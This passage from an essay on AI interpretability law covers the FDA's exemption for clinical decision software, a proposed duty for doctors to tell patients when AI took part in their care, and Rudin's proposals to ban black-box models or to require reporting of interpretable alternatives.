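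A black-box model could therefore pass. Suppose a network recommends an antibiotic and shows the patient's symptoms, earlier treatment and relevant guidelines. A doctor could use that information to judge the recommendation without knowing how the network combined it. She would be reviewing the recommendation more than the model, which works best when she could have reached the same decision herself. This kind of review is less useful if the network reports a risk of 17%, because she cannot derive that figure from the patient's records.

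Software meant for urgent decisions also fails this condition, because the FDA does not accept that a doctor has time to review it independently. The FDA would not regulate a program as a device if it estimated someone's future risk of heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, provided it met the other conditions. It would regulate the same program if it predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. By this reasoning, a sepsis alarm that calls for immediate treatment would probably fail the condition, even if its formula were published.

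Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. For most AI devices, the maker gets permission by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. This requires evidence of performance and safety but not a readable model. The small number of trials with patient outcomes suggests that this standard is much lower than the one London has in mind.

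Software that analyses images fails the first condition, however clear its reasoning is. Mirai and AsymMirai would both be devices, as would a prototype network that shows a radiologist every comparison. Developers therefore cannot avoid review by making image software interpretable, which removes one possible incentive to do so.

The exemption depends on the program's input. If a radiologist reports a suspicious breast lesion in words, the FDA treats the report as medical information, and a program that combines it with the patient's age could qualify, but a program that finds the lesion in the image could not. Similarly, the FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but not a continuous glucose monitor's readings. This makes some sense as a safety rule, because a doctor can check a written finding more easily than a pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

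Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is also a device, since the exemption covers only advice to health professionals.

### What doctors must tell patients

A doctor who understands a model's limits might still not mention the model to the patient. Informed consent law requires doctors to disclose facts that matter to a decision about care. In some American states, that means what a reasonable patient would want to know, the standard set out in the 1972 case *Canterbury v. Spence*, while in others it means what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

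Under the patient's standard, doctors must disclose facts that a reasonable patient would consider important to a decision about care. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that AI's part in a diagnosis can be such a fact. Courts already treat it as relevant that a different surgeon operated, a trainee took part or an outside firm read a scan. Rodriguez imagines a patient who is told by a trusted doctor that an MRI shows no tumour, then learns weeks later that an algorithm had ruled it out.

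The proposed rule would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it plays a meaningful part in diagnosis or treatment, rather than serving as a background tool. It would not require them to explain the algorithm, and it would not give patients a right to veto its use or to have a purely human diagnosis. The rule is practical because a radiologist can say that a network helped read a scan without knowing how the network works.

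The boundary would be hard to draw. Software that moves a scan to the top of the list may affect how soon a patient gets treatment, even if it plays no part in the diagnosis. In a screening programme like MASAI, the score determines whether a second radiologist looks at the images. Doctors also use textbooks, calculators and colleagues' opinions without listing them all, and a notice on every form could go unread.

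Such a duty might also be hard to enforce. In an ordinary consent claim, the patient must usually show that proper disclosure would have changed the decision and that the treatment caused harm, so someone who would have accepted the scan anyway has a weak claim. The MRI patient might want a second reading, but to ask for one, they would need to know both that the hospital used the system and how often it misses tumours. Under Rodriguez's rule, they would learn only that the hospital used it.

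### Rudin's proposals and the existing rules

Rudin makes two proposals that go beyond most of these rules. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | What would satisfy it |
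|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Precedent in Wisconsin | Disclosure of the scores and answers, with written warnings |
| *Pickett* | Precedent in New Jersey | Disclosure of source code and development records |
| *Arteaga* | Precedent in New Jersey | Disclosure of error rates and details of the search |
| Federal Rule 707 | Stalled draft | Usually an expert's explanation; possibly strong validation |
| GDPR, Article 15 | In force | An intelligible summary of how the system used the data |
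| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law; Commission proposed a later start | Disclosure of accuracy and limits, and a design people can oversee |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Law; original start August 2026 | A summary of the system's role and the main reasons |
| FDA, independent review | Current guidance, not binding | A summary of methods and tests, with facts about the patient |
| Disclosure of AI to patients | Proposal | A statement that AI took part |
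| Right to a glass box | Proposal | A readable model, unless the state justifies an exception |
| Rudin's ban | Proposal | A readable model if one is equally accurate |
| Rudin's reporting duty | Proposal | Disclosure of the accuracy of readable alternatives |

She wants the law involved partly because of how companies make money. A company can charge for each COMPAS report, but it is hard to see who would pay for a three-rule list that anyone can apply for free. If courts only buy what companies sell, they may never see the cheaper alternative, even when it is just as accurate.

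The ban would in effect require the maker of a secret but apparently simple tool, such as COMPAS, to publish its formula, even if the formula is a trade secret. It would apply to a deep network only once someone had built an interpretable alternative that was as accurate. Hospitals could keep using Mirai, for instance, because the interpretable alternative, AsymMirai, is less accurate.

It would also need to define "the same performance". The combined rule system for donor kidneys was slightly less accurate than XGBoost, so which of them hospitals could use would depend on how large a gap was allowed. A regulator might reasonably accept a larger loss of accuracy in a bail score than in cancer screening. And a company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to search hard for a model that would make the black box illegal.

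The reporting duty sets no fixed threshold and leaves the choice to the buyer. It would fit into existing rules with little change. The FDA already recommends that developers describe their validation studies, and Article 13 requires them to state a system's accuracy. Neither covers how a simpler model performed on the same cases. Developers could add that result as one more row in their results table, and a hospital or court could then see what it gains from the black box.

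That row could mislead if the company put little work into the simple model. An independent tester could run the comparison instead, or the company could release enough data for others to try to beat its figure. Privacy law would limit the release of patient records, but court records that are already public, such as those from Broward County, are easier to share.
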